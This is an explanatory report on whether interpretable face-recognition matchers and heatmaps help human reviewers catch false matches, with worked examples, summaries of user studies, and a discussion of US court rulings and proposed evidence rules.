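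If f_ij is the amount moved from probe patch i to candidate patch j, and q_i and g_j are the network's numbers for those patches, then

EMD = smallest possible Σ Σ f_ij × (1 − cos(q_i, g_j))

where the amounts leaving or entering a patch must equal its weight. Solving this for a whole gallery is slow, so an ordinary matcher first selects 100 candidates and the patch comparison only re-ranks them. The final distance is a mixture:

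distance = 0.7 × EMD + 0.3 × (1 − match score)

Suppose that each face has two patches of equal weight, one for the eyes and one for the mouth. The two eye patches are 0.2 apart, the two mouth patches are 0.4 apart, and the eye patch of either face is much further from the mouth patch of the other. The plan that moves the weight the least total distance matches eyes to eyes and mouth to mouth, so the EMD is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. If the ordinary match score is 0.46, the final distance is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37.

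The explanation is a "flow" picture, which rebuilds the probe from pieces of the candidate's photograph. In the place of each probe patch, it shows the candidate patch that received most of its earth, darkened if the amount was small. The picture leaves out three things:

- It does not show similarity. If the mouths were 0.7 apart instead of 0.4, the cheapest plan and the picture would be the same, although the EMD would rise to 0.45.
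- It does not show the ordinary match score, which accounts for 0.16 of the 0.37 in this example.
- It shows only the largest of the 64 flows from each patch.

The first omission is the most dangerous. The earth mover's distance requires all of the probe's weight to be matched to something, so even a stranger's face supplies a patch for every part of the probe. Phan and Nguyen also drew most of their pictures with 16 large patches, which people find easier to read, but used 64 for their main results because that was slightly more accurate. A reviewer given the clearer picture would see a different calculation from the one that ranked the candidates.

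The table shows how often the right person ranked first, in percent, before and after re-ranking.

| Probe images | Matcher | Ordinary score | With patch matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (LFW) | ArcFace | 98.48 | 98.60 |
| Random crops (LFW) | ArcFace | 87.35 | 96.16 |
| Masks (CALFW) | ArcFace | 96.81 | 99.92 |
| Sunglasses (CALFW) | ArcFace | 51.11 | 54.95 |
| Profiles (CFP) | ArcFace | 84.84 | 85.56 |
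| Sunglasses (CFP) | CosFace | 88.72 | 82.22 |

Phan and Nguyen write that their method consistently beats the ordinary ranking for all models and occlusions, but the last row, from their own appendix, contradicts this. The large gains came with cropped and masked probes made from photographs whose originals stayed in the gallery, so the method could succeed by finding the same photograph again. An investigator with a still from a shop camera would not have its original in the gallery. When the probes were profiles and the gallery held only frontal photographs, the gain was less than a point. In a fairer test, which compared pairs of masked faces, the patch distance raised the accuracy of three matchers by 0.6, 1.7 and 4.3 points.

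The distance combines the ordinary score with patch matching because patch matching alone was less accurate on ordinary photographs, ranking the right person first in only about 95% of searches. The picture omits the ordinary score, even though that score keeps the method accurate on the easiest images.

### The faster version and its separate heatmap

*Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023) replaces the transport problem with a transformer, a network that lets every patch exchange information with every other patch, including those of the other photograph. It then computes one list of numbers for each face:

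score = cos(u(A, B), v(A, B))

Here u and v each depend on both photographs, whereas an ordinary template depends on only one. The thief's list of numbers would be different for every candidate, so an agency could not compute it once and store it.

This model re-ranked candidates for 11,914 masked probes in 24 seconds, while DeepFace-EMD took 53. It put the right person first in 99.29% of searches, compared with 99.79% for DeepFace-EMD. It scored 99.28% on pairs from LFW and 73.00% on masked pairs, compared with 98.02% and 70.75% for the ordinary matcher it builds on.

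It is the least interpretable of these designs, despite its title. The formula is no more readable than ArcFace's, and the researchers found the transformer's raw attention values uninformative to users. They instead multiplied the numbers for each patch of one face by the average over all the patches of the other:

heat at patch i = p_i · (average of the other face's patches)

These values do not add up to the score or appear anywhere in it. They form a post-hoc heatmap that needs testing as much as any other, even if it helped users in a small study.

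### Patches processed in isolation

RRFNet, the matcher that Ozturk and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the main fault of xCos. It cuts the face into overlapping patches and runs each one through the network separately, so pixels outside a patch cannot influence its numbers. RRFNet-28 uses 33 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and RRFNet-56 uses five of 56 by 56. The template is simply the average over the patches. If a_i and b_j are the lists of numbers for the patches of the two faces, the match score is

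score = Σ Σ (a_i · b_j) / (‖Σ a_i‖ × ‖Σ b_j‖)

Each face has 33 patches, so the score is a sum of 1,089 comparisons, all divided by the same number. The 33 comparisons involving a particular patch add up to that patch's exact contribution, and the contributions of all the patches in one face add up to the score.

Reviewers could still misread them in two ways. The first is to treat a contribution as the amount that the score would fall without the patch. Suppose that a face has only two patches, whose lists of numbers are equally long and perpendicular to each other. The eyes contribute 0.36 and the mouth 0.10, for a score of 0.46. Leaving out the mouth removes its 0.10 but also makes ‖Σ a_i‖ smaller by a factor of √2, so the score becomes

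0.36 × √2 ≈ 0.51

The match gets stronger without a region that counted in its favour.

An analyst can at least find this out exactly, by leaving patches out of the sum. This requires no black squares or invented skin, so nobody has to decide what should replace a hidden region. For the two bearded men, an analyst would drop every patch that contains part of a beard and recompute the score. RRFNet-28 also lost almost no accuracy when Ozturk and colleagues masked 20% or 40% of the patches during training, which suggests that developers could prepare it for missing patches. This test works for false matches as well as true ones, and it is the best practical argument for the design.

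A bright eye patch does not necessarily resemble the other man's eye, and assuming that it does is the second misreading. RRFNet compares every patch with every other, and in matching LFW pairs, only 46.2% of patches were most similar to the patch in the same position. For frontal and profile pairs, the figure was 20.3%. Part of an eye's contribution may therefore come from its similarity to a cheek, but the heatmap shows only 33 totals.

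### What does readability cost?

Ozturk and colleagues also built a simpler matcher that compares only patches in the same position and multiplies each similarity by a fixed weight:

score = Σ w_i × cos(a_i, b_i)

The weights are the same for every pair of photographs, so a developer could publish them before any case arises. This design comes closest of all these designs to the definition in Duke Law (2026), where interpretable AI sets out the factors and weights behind a prediction. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of the two designs classified correctly, compared with ArcFace, which was trained on the same photographs, and BagNet, an earlier design that also restricts receptive fields.

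| Matcher | LFW | Frontal against profile | Facial hair differs | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.82 | 99.27 | 93.70 | 95.09 |
| BagNet-33 | 99.67 | 98.81 | 86.15 | 92.75 |
| Fixed positions, small patches | 99.67 | 96.99 | 93.60 | 93.12 |
| Fixed positions, large patches | 99.82 | 99.10 | 95.65 | 95.18 |
| RRFNet-28 | 99.77 | 99.30 | 94.47 | 95.07 |
| RRFNet-56 | 99.75 | 99.37 | 95.80 | 95.46 |

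On these tests, Garrett and Rudin are right that a more interpretable design need not be less accurate. RRFNet-28 is as accurate as ArcFace, and RRFNet-56 is more accurate, with a third fewer errors on the pairs with different facial hair. The main drawback is computing time. RRFNet-28 took 81 hours to train, compared with 17 for ArcFace, and takes almost three times as long for each comparison.

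But the version that would be easiest to explain to a jury, with small patches and fixed positions, is less accurate. Its error rate on frontal and profile pairs is 3.01%, about four times ArcFace's. Larger patches recover nearly all of the lost accuracy, but they make each term of the sum less specific. A single patch from the centre of the face, covering a quarter of the crop, classified 99.72% of LFW pairs correctly, so knowing that this patch contributed most adds little to knowing that the faces matched.

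The table also doesn't include results at the strict thresholds needed to search a large gallery. An agency would need to know the error rates at those thresholds before replacing its matcher with RRFNet.

### A readable sum of unreadable terms

Suppose RRFNet-28 matches the two bearded men and a patch on the chin contributes 0.12 to the score. That number is exact, and only the pixels in the patch can have produced it. But like a heatmap, it does not show whether the matcher used the beard, the edge of the jaw or the shadow in that patch, because a network of about a hundred layers turned all three into a single set of 512 numbers.

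Smaller patches would leave fewer possible explanations for the score but never only one, because even a few pixels of skin have both a texture and a brightness. To tell whether the jaw or the beard affected the score, an analyst has to change one of them in the photograph and score the pair again, as with an ordinary matcher. RRFNet makes the result easier to check because an edit to the chin can change only the patches that contain it, and any change in their 512 numbers must come from the edit.

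To fully meet Garrett and Rudin's standard, a matcher would have to add up terms that a juror could name, such as the width of the nose or the position of a scar. Early face recognition used named measurements, but none of these four designs does, so their accuracy does not show how accurate a fully interpretable matcher would be.

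## Do explanations help the people who review matches?

There is little evidence that heatmaps help reviewers reject false matches, a benefit that could make even a flawed explanation worth showing. Showing people the system's decision clearly changes their judgements, but adding a heatmap usually makes little further difference. In one experiment, adding a heatmap seems to have made people accept more of the system's mistakes. A small study of face matching found a large benefit, but it did not report how people performed when the matcher was wrong.

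### Reviewers without explanations

People often make mistakes when they compare strangers' faces, even when it is their job. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had passport officers compare photographs with the people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and they were no more accurate than students. Some officers did very well, but this was unrelated to their training or years of experience.

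Reviewing a candidate list is even harder. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built a test from real Australian passport photographs and the kind of software passport staff use to detect fraud. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant (for adults, 9.7 years older on average). Participants had to find the applicant or say that the applicant was not in the list.

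The 36 students in the first experiment were right about 45.1% of adults, 41.1% of adolescents and 39.0% of children. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% but missed every fraud. The test is so difficult because the software has already removed the strangers who are easy to rule out, as it would in a search for the shop thief.

In the second experiment, 24 passport officers who checked such lists at work, and had averaged 8.2 years in the job, did no better than 48 untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who compared faces in suspected fraud cases, scored about 20 percentage points higher. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, which used the same test, students got 46% of the lists right, forensic examiners 69% and super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces) 76%. The two expert groups were too small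 to show which was better.

These scores may not carry over directly to daily work. White and colleagues put the applicant in half of the lists to get enough data, but in many real applications a list rarely contains the person the reviewer is looking for.

Matchers have improved a great deal. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) write in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* that the best matchers rival trained forensic examiners. They still see two reasons to keep a person involved: people can tell when automatic matching is inappropriate, and they can take over when it fails. But a reviewer who never disagrees with the matcher can't correct its mistakes.

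### What the system's decision does to a reviewer

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann tested how people respond to a system's decisions. Each pair of faces came with a label that supposedly gave an algorithm's decision. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, the label was correct for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. People were more accurate when the label was correct and less accurate when it was wrong, even though they had been told to ignore it. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a machine's advice automation bias.

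Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels might distract people from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this idea with 376 volunteers, 33 of whom they excluded for misjudging pairs of well-known celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other two also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer for one group and to a human for the other. Each pair carried either label equally often, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

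The labels still moved the ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers trusted humans less than computers to identify people, but a label attributed to a human influenced them as much as one attributed to a computer.

The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match. Psychologists call this level the criterion, and it works like a matcher's threshold. Volunteers with labels were as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones as those without, so the labels did not work by distracting them.

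A simple model shows what this does to the errors. Suppose that a reviewer's impressions of similarity follow a bell curve, centred on 0 for pairs of strangers and on 2 for pairs of the same person, with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer accepts a match if the impression exceeds the criterion c. Then

share of false matches caught = Φ(c)

share of true matches accepted = Φ(2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Now suppose that the system proposes 1,000 matches, of which 950 are true and 50 are false:

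| What the reviewer sees | Criterion | True matches accepted (of 950) | False matches caught (of 50) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 1.0 | 799 | 42 | 841 |
| photographs and the word "match" | 0.5 | 887 | 35 | 922 |
| photographs, "match" and a persuasive heatmap | 0.0 | 928 | 25 | 953 |
| nothing, and accepts every match | – | 950 | 0 | 950 |

The numbers are invented, and the third row assumes that a heatmap lowers the criterion as much as the label does. Overall accuracy rises from 84% to 95%, but the false matches that get past the reviewer also rise, from 8 to 25. A vendor could truthfully advertise the heatmap as improving accuracy, even though a reviewer who accepted everything without looking would be almost as accurate and would catch no false matches.

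The effect on overall accuracy depends on how many of the proposed matches are true. If only 50 of the 1,000 were true, as might happen in searches that always return somebody, lowering the criterion from 1 to 0 would reduce overall accuracy from 84% to 52%. A study of explanations therefore has to report accuracy separately for true and false matches, because the same increase in reviewers' gullibility can raise or lower overall accuracy.

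Later experiments found conditions that strengthen the bias. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's decision influenced people more when the faces were masked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people also rely on the algorithm more when they have to hurry. An officer in the street who compares a blurred still with six candidates may have both a difficult image and little time.

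Advice from a good system can still be useful. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* found that it helped people notice mismatches when these were rare, as they are at a border where nearly every traveller is genuine, but could also bias them. Ideally, reviewers would correct the system when it was wrong and follow its advice when they were wrong, so that together they did better than either alone. The paper describes the results of earlier face-matching studies as far from that ideal.

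### Age guesses with good, faulty and random heatmaps

To find out what an explanation adds, an experiment needs a group that sees only the system's decision. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, included one. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs, most of them with help from a neural network. All of the network's predictions came from the same model, but the heatmaps beside them differed in quality:

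- One group saw the model's own heatmaps, made with integrated gradients.
- Another saw heatmaps from a second model, which had learned to use the brightness of the background as a clue to age.
- A third saw random blobs placed around the edge of the picture, which had nothing to do with any model.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| photograph only | 10.0 |
| photograph and prediction | 8.4 |
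| the same, with the model's own heatmap | 8.0 |
| the same, with the background model's heatmap | 8.5 |
| the same, with a random heatmap | 8.7 |

The model's prediction helped, but none of the heatmaps made a statistically significant difference. The average error was also 8.0 years when the model was introduced as a fallible teammate named Pat, with a picture of a robot, and when an extra group saw random heatmaps but received no information about the model's accuracy. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

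Participants also trusted the predictions about equally whichever heatmap they saw. Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a participant's guess and the model's prediction. Guesses were 0.4 years closer to the prediction when participants saw the model's own heatmap than when they saw the prediction alone, and 0.5 years further away when they saw a background or random heatmap. None of these differences was significant, even for photographs where the model was badly wrong.

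On average, participants rated the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. Some noticed that the random maps made no sense, and one said the model had done poorly at finding the face but that its age estimates sounded about right. A police force would learn very little by asking its officers whether they found the heatmaps reasonable.

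Chu and colleagues also divided the guesses by whether the person and the model were accurate:

| Change in error compared with no help, in years | Person accurate, model inaccurate | Person inaccurate, model accurate |
|---|---|---|
| prediction only | +1.1 | −2.3 |
| with the model's own heatmap | +1.1 | −3.2 |
| with the background model's heatmap | +1.2 | −2.5 |
| with a random heatmap | +0.8 | −2.8 |

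The table suggests that bad predictions misled people who would otherwise have done well, and that the model's own heatmap did not protect them. But the researchers appear to have sorted people by their final guesses, which the predictions had already influenced. Anyone completely misled by a bad prediction would have been left out of the "person accurate" column, so that column may understate the harm.

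Heatmaps may be especially unhelpful for guessing ages. They can highlight the wrinkles around the eyes, but they can't show how old a person with such wrinkles is. Chu and colleagues also tried a short general guide to the features that mattered most, the areas around the eyes and the lines on the face. When people saw no model predictions, the guide reduced their errors by 1.2 years, while individual heatmaps had no significant effect.

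### Real or synthetic faces

Detecting synthetic faces is closer to reviewing a match, because the answer is either right or wrong. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) showed 1,260 online participants 18 faces without help and then 18 with a detector's decision, a heatmap or both. Without help, participants correctly classified 65.7% of real faces and 51.9% of synthetic ones.

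Seeing only the detector's decision raised people's overall accuracy from about 56% to 59%, or to 61% with a better detector. Adding the heatmap brought accuracy back to about 56%, the same as with the heatmap alone. Yet people generally agreed with the detector more often when they saw both the decision and the heatmap, which Boyd and colleagues interpret as greater confidence in it.

They do not report accuracy separately for the detector's right and wrong decisions, but some algebra reveals which way it moved. Let p be the share of the detector's decisions that are right, a the share of those that people accept, and b the share of its wrong decisions that they accept. Since there are only two possible answers,

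accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

agreement − accuracy = (1 − p) × (2b − 1)

When people saw a heatmap along with the detector's decision, they agreed with the detector more often but were less accurate. The detector and the faces were the same, so people must have accepted more of its wrong decisions. This is the best evidence here that a heatmap can make reviewers worse at catching errors, but the differences were a few percentage points, and nobody seems to have checked whether the same happens with matches.

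The design may have contributed to the result. The heatmap was an animation that cycled through maps from ten models in ten seconds, which could have confused people more than a single still picture. The detectors were also only about 50% and 60% accurate, so people had little to gain from agreeing with them.

Boyd and colleagues then tested how a claim about accuracy affects people. In each of four further groups, 50 participants saw decisions without heatmaps from a detector that was right 60% or 90% of the time. The screen stated either the true figure or the other one. The last two columns do not appear in the paper but follow from the formulas above:

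| True accuracy | Stated accuracy | Participants' accuracy | When the detector was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 59.6% | 63% | 55% |
| 60% | 90% | 60.8% | 67% | 52% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 64% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.2% | 67% | 49% |

When people were told that the weaker detector was more accurate than it was, they were slightly more accurate on average but slightly worse at catching its mistakes, as in the invented example. The groups were small, so chance could explain the differences. But an agency that looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the false claim had helped.

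People were less likely to follow a detector that was wrong 90% of the time, though. Their agreement with it fell to 47.6%, and their accuracy was 56.6%, about the same as without help. They had apparently noticed that its decisions often contradicted what they saw. When a good matcher reports a match, it is nearly always right, so reviewers have little reason to become suspicious before they see a false one.

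### Masked faces and 21 students

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from *Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers*, which compares faces patch by patch with a transformer. In its study, 21 graduate students judged whether pairs of faces, partly covered by digital masks or sunglasses, showed the same person. For each of four conditions, each student saw five training examples and then judged 15 pairs.

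| Explanation | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 172 of 315 | 54.6% |
| heatmap from an ordinary matcher | 220 of 315 | 69.8% |
| heatmap from the transformer | 233 of 315 | 74.0% |
| flow picture from DeepFace-EMD | 237 of 315 | 75.2% |

(The counts are calculated from the percentages.) The improvement of 15 to 21 percentage points is much larger than any in the other two experiments. The two best methods differ by only four answers, so the study doesn't show which is better.

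It is unclear what caused the improvement, because no group saw the matcher's decision without an explanation. The explanations may have helped mainly by revealing the decision. Maps of matching pairs may look different from maps of non-matching pairs, for example by having more bright areas, and the students could have learned to recognise the difference from the training examples. If so, showing them only the decision might have helped just as much.

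The paper also does not report how often the matchers were right about these pairs, or how the students did when the matchers were wrong. A student who had learned to read the matcher's decision from the map would benefit when that decision was correct but be misled by a false match. Each condition also seems to have used its own 15 pairs, and some sets may have been easier than others. The study justifies a larger experiment with a decision-only group, but not giving the maps to investigators yet.

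### The pattern in 68 studies

Most research on how heatmaps affect their users involves non-biometric images. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies, 47 of which compared heatmaps with no explanation. Among those 47 studies, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found a harm, and 70% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes, and a benefit in a single condition counts as much as a consistent one.

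The task explains much of this variation. Heatmaps were most useful to people checking the model itself, for example to discover that it relied on something it should not use. In those tasks, they mostly helped when the model was wrong. When people had to judge the image instead, heatmaps helped less often, and only when the model was right. For instance, doctors judged more accurately whether a patient had a disease when the heatmap explained a correct diagnosis by the model.

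This suggests that heatmaps are better suited to a matcher's developers than to its reviewers. A developer who looks at hundreds of maps might discover that the matcher often relies on baseball caps and fix the problem. An investigator with one still and one custody photograph has to decide whether they show the same man, and Müller found no benefit in that kind of task when the model was wrong. Developers can still miss faults, because some stop looking once they have found an obvious one.

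Müller also found that automatic scores of heatmap quality typically don't match the results of studies of human performance. A heatmap method that scores well on the deletion test may therefore be no more useful to reviewers than one that scores poorly.

### How a heatmap might influence a reviewer

One proposed mechanism is attention. If the map of the thief's face marks the nose, a reviewer may study the nose and overlook a difference in the ears. Müller cites a study in which chess players missed important features that the heatmap did not mark. In the age experiment, people reported examining the marked wrinkles, but this did not make their guesses more accurate. Howard and colleagues ruled out distraction only for labels, which do not point to any part of the face. None of the face experiments described here tracked where people looked, so this mechanism remains plausible but untested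 for faces.

Giving people a reason for a decision, whatever the reason is, doesn't reliably increase their trust. The age experiment tested this directly with random heatmaps, which did not significantly increase trust. In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) asked people to judge with an AI's help whether someone in a photograph was drowsy or obese. In the harder task, detecting drowsiness from a face, merely showing a heatmap reduced trust in the AI. But in Boyd and colleagues' study, people agreed with the detector more often when they saw its heatmap.

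People may instead trust a map that marks what they expect to see. Maehigashi and colleagues had other participants rate how well they could interpret each heatmap, and in the drowsiness task, maps with higher ratings increased trust. Müller likewise reports that people tend to assume the model is right when the heatmap marks informative areas. But the faulty maps in the age experiment did not significantly reduce trust, although they often marked the background. People agreed more with Boyd and colleagues' better detector, whose maps were closer to the areas people had marked. That detector was also more accurate, so it is hard to tell which difference increased agreement.

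If this third mechanism is real, it would be a particular problem in face matching, because face heatmaps usually mark the eyes and nose even when the match is false. A reviewer who took every sensible map as support for the match would become more confident in false matches as well as true ones. Müller suggests a similar reason for some of the failures in the review, where heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions looked almost identical.

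### Would trained examiners do better?

None of the experiments with explanations described here tested trained facial examiners. The participants were online workers or students. The specialist-image groups in Müller's review worked with medical scans, sonar and chess.

Examiners might resist a misleading heatmap better than students do, because they are more accurate to begin with and express doubt differently. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners comparing faces used all of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers mostly chose answers near the ends. Examiners also agreed with each other more. Both groups had some insight into their own accuracy, so a doubtful answer is a useful sign that a case needs another opinion. An explanation that made examiners more confident about false matches would make that sign less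 reliable, even if their final answers stayed the same.

Heatmaps can mislead experts too. In one of the medical studies that Müller reviewed, they led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. Examiners may also have more time than the officers and volunteers in these experiments. Howard and colleagues note that a forensic examination can take weeks or months, whereas security staff may have to decide within seconds or minutes. So a result from trained examiners would not show how a heatmap affects an officer at a border gate.

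## What do courts and regulators require?

American courts mostly ask whether a method is reliable and whether the defence had a fair chance to test it. The European Union's AI Act mainly requires information about the system and checks by people. Neither requires a heatmap. In many cases, courts never see the match as evidence, because police treat it as a lead and present other evidence at trial.

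### From a video still to an arrest

In November 2019, a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with a pistol. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) records how the police got from the surveillance footage to a suspect:

1. Detectives sent a still to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image.
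2. They instead sent all the footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there chose a still, searched the department's databases and offered Arteaga as a "possible match".
3. The New Jersey detectives put his photograph among five others in each of two photo arrays.
4. The employee and the store manager, shown one array each, both picked him.
5. A grand jury indicted him for robbery and other offences.

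Arteaga denied involvement and said he had never been to New Jersey. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), the police had little other evidence.

A heatmap could describe only the match score in the second step. It would not show that another centre had searched and found nothing, or why the detective in New York forwarded this candidate rather than the next one. The photo arrays then made the identification appear to rest on two eyewitnesses rather than on the search. As the New Jersey Appellate Division noted, if the match is a mistake, the real robber is not in the array, so the witness cannot pick him.

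The witness may also pick the suspect because of the same resemblance that produced the match. A search through a large gallery finds people who look like the robber, so an innocent man ranked first will probably look familiar to someone who saw the robbery. An investigator who treats the match and the witness's choice as independent evidence may be counting the same resemblance twice.

The ruling did not decide whether Arteaga was the robber. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020, which The New York Times reported that June, was a mistake. Somebody had stolen watches from a shop, and a face recognition search using a still from the shop's camera returned Williams's driving licence photograph. Detectives showed the photograph in a lineup to a security contractor, who had watched the footage but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and police arrested him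 outside his home. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show that it was another man.

The matcher made the first error, and the array should have caught it, but the only "witness" had nothing to compare the array with except the same footage. An explanation of the match score would probably not have prevented the arrest. If the match had depended on the thief's cap or a shadow, covering them and scoring the pair again might have revealed that. If the two men had similar features, an accurate heatmap would have marked those features and made the match look more convincing. Comparing the two photographs carefully, or asking where Williams had been that day, would have been a better safeguard.

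### What the defence can find out

Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items about the search. The State handed over the matched photograph, the first ten candidates with their scores, and an analyst's handwritten notes. The trial judge refused the rest. She reasoned that the search had only produced a photograph of someone who resembled the robber, and that the grounds for arrest came from the witnesses.

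The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in June 2023. It held that Arteaga needed the material to test the technology's reliability so that he could challenge the witnesses and the investigation, raise reasonable doubt and point to other possible culprits. The court required the State to obtain the material from New York because the technology was novel and untested and its errors might clear him. But it let the witnesses' identifications stand.

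In one of the 13 items, the defence lawyers asked for a list of the measurements and "nodal points" that the software used, with the weight of each. The court similarly described face recognition as a map of the distances between facial features. That description fits early systems, but not a modern network like ArcFace. The vendor of a modern system could truthfully reply that no such list exists, and the defence would learn nothing about the match.

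Source code would be of limited help because a neural network's code sets out the calculations, but the numbers learned in training determine the results. For a single match, an expert would learn more from being allowed to run the same version of the matcher on altered copies of the two photographs.

Trial judges began to treat the 13 items as a standard list. In a murder case against Tybear Miles, the judge ordered disclosure of all 13, and the New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) refused to hear the State's appeal because the State did not dispute that it had used face recognition. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) rejected the use of a standard list. Under the unanimous ruling of June 24, 2026, disclosure depends on the facts of each case, but basic information about the software and its use will usually be the minimum for a fair trial.

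| What the defence asked for | Arteaga, 2023 | Miles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| name and version of the software | yes | yes |
| source code | yes | not on the present record |
| facial measurements and their weights | yes | not mentioned by name |
| error rates | yes | key metrics, including public documentation |
| results in NIST's tests | yes | yes |
| original and edited probe images | yes | yes |
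| matched photograph and candidate list | already supplied, with ten candidates | partly supplied already |
| meaning of the scores | yes | yes |
| information about the database | yes | yes |
| analyst's report, name and training | yes | yes |

When a defendant requests proprietary material such as source code, the court now applies a test from an earlier case about DNA software. The State must first show good cause to keep the material secret. The defendant must then show a "particularized need", which depends partly on how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it, and whether a protective order could safeguard the company's secrets. Arteaga had a detailed declaration from an expert, but Miles did not, and his lawyer told the court that he didn't know how helpful the code would be.

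The Miles case shows why the ordinary records matter. An informant watched footage from two blocks away, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy", and gave police an Instagram username. An officer ran a search with the account's profile picture and reported "a positive match" with Miles. The State later produced the results of what appear to be two searches. Photographs of Miles took the first five places in one, but he ranked eighth of ten in the other.

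The candidate list shows that seven candidates ranked above Miles, which a heatmap comparing his photo with the profile picture could not show. Even a correct match would have established only that Miles was the man in the profile picture. No witness identified him as the gunman, and no camera recorded the shooting.

Both rulings concern disclosure. They do not require the State to give an intelligible reason for a match or to prove the matcher accurate before using it as a lead. A heatmap or a list of active template features would not replace any of the records in the table. If an analyst had looked at a heatmap when choosing a candidate, though, the defence could reasonably argue that it belongs to the record of how the police used the software. (The privacy group EPIC, in EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), describes the Miles ruling as requiring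 disclosure of any use in criminal cases. The court's own wording, "in most cases", is more cautious.)

### The test for expert evidence

A match that the prosecution does present at trial faces a stricter test. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that four things are more likely true than not. For the shop thief's still and its score of 0.46, they would mean roughly this:

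| Requirement | What the prosecution would have to show |
|---|---|
| the evidence helps the jury | the score tells jurors something they could not see for themselves |
| it rests on sufficient facts or data | the still contains enough detail for a comparison |
| the principles and methods are reliable | the matcher has a known, low error rate on images of this kind |
| the expert applied them reliably to the case | the software cropped the right face, and nobody edited the still in a way that affected the score |

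Under *Daubert*, a 1993 U.S. Supreme Court decision, judges assess a method's reliability by considering whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it. New Jersey courts used to consider mainly general acceptance, under the older *Frye* test, but the state's Supreme Court moved to the *Daubert* approach in 2023.

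Rule 702 therefore requires proven accuracy, and a heatmap contributes little to that. It might help with the fourth requirement, for example by showing that the matcher had responded to a second face at the edge of the picture. But an expert's testimony that "the matcher relied on the nose" is another opinion that must satisfy Rule 702. The expert would need evidence about that particular heatmap, because even a good heatmap method can fail on a single pair of images. Feature analysis has even less support, since nobody has published a test of it on a real false match.

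The test also has a large gap, because it applies only to evidence that a party offers through an expert. In Arteaga's case, the prosecution planned to offer only the eyewitnesses, so the trial judge saw no need for a reliability hearing on the software. It is also unclear whether Rule 702 applies when an officer without technical knowledge reports what the computer found. As an extreme example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). A written explanation that invents details about a match could reach a jury in the same way.

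### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers tried to close the second part of this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of face recognition with a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not law. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and that public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026, the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to republish it yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

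The committee made little progress in the autumn. Experts who met with it on October 15 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On November 3, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

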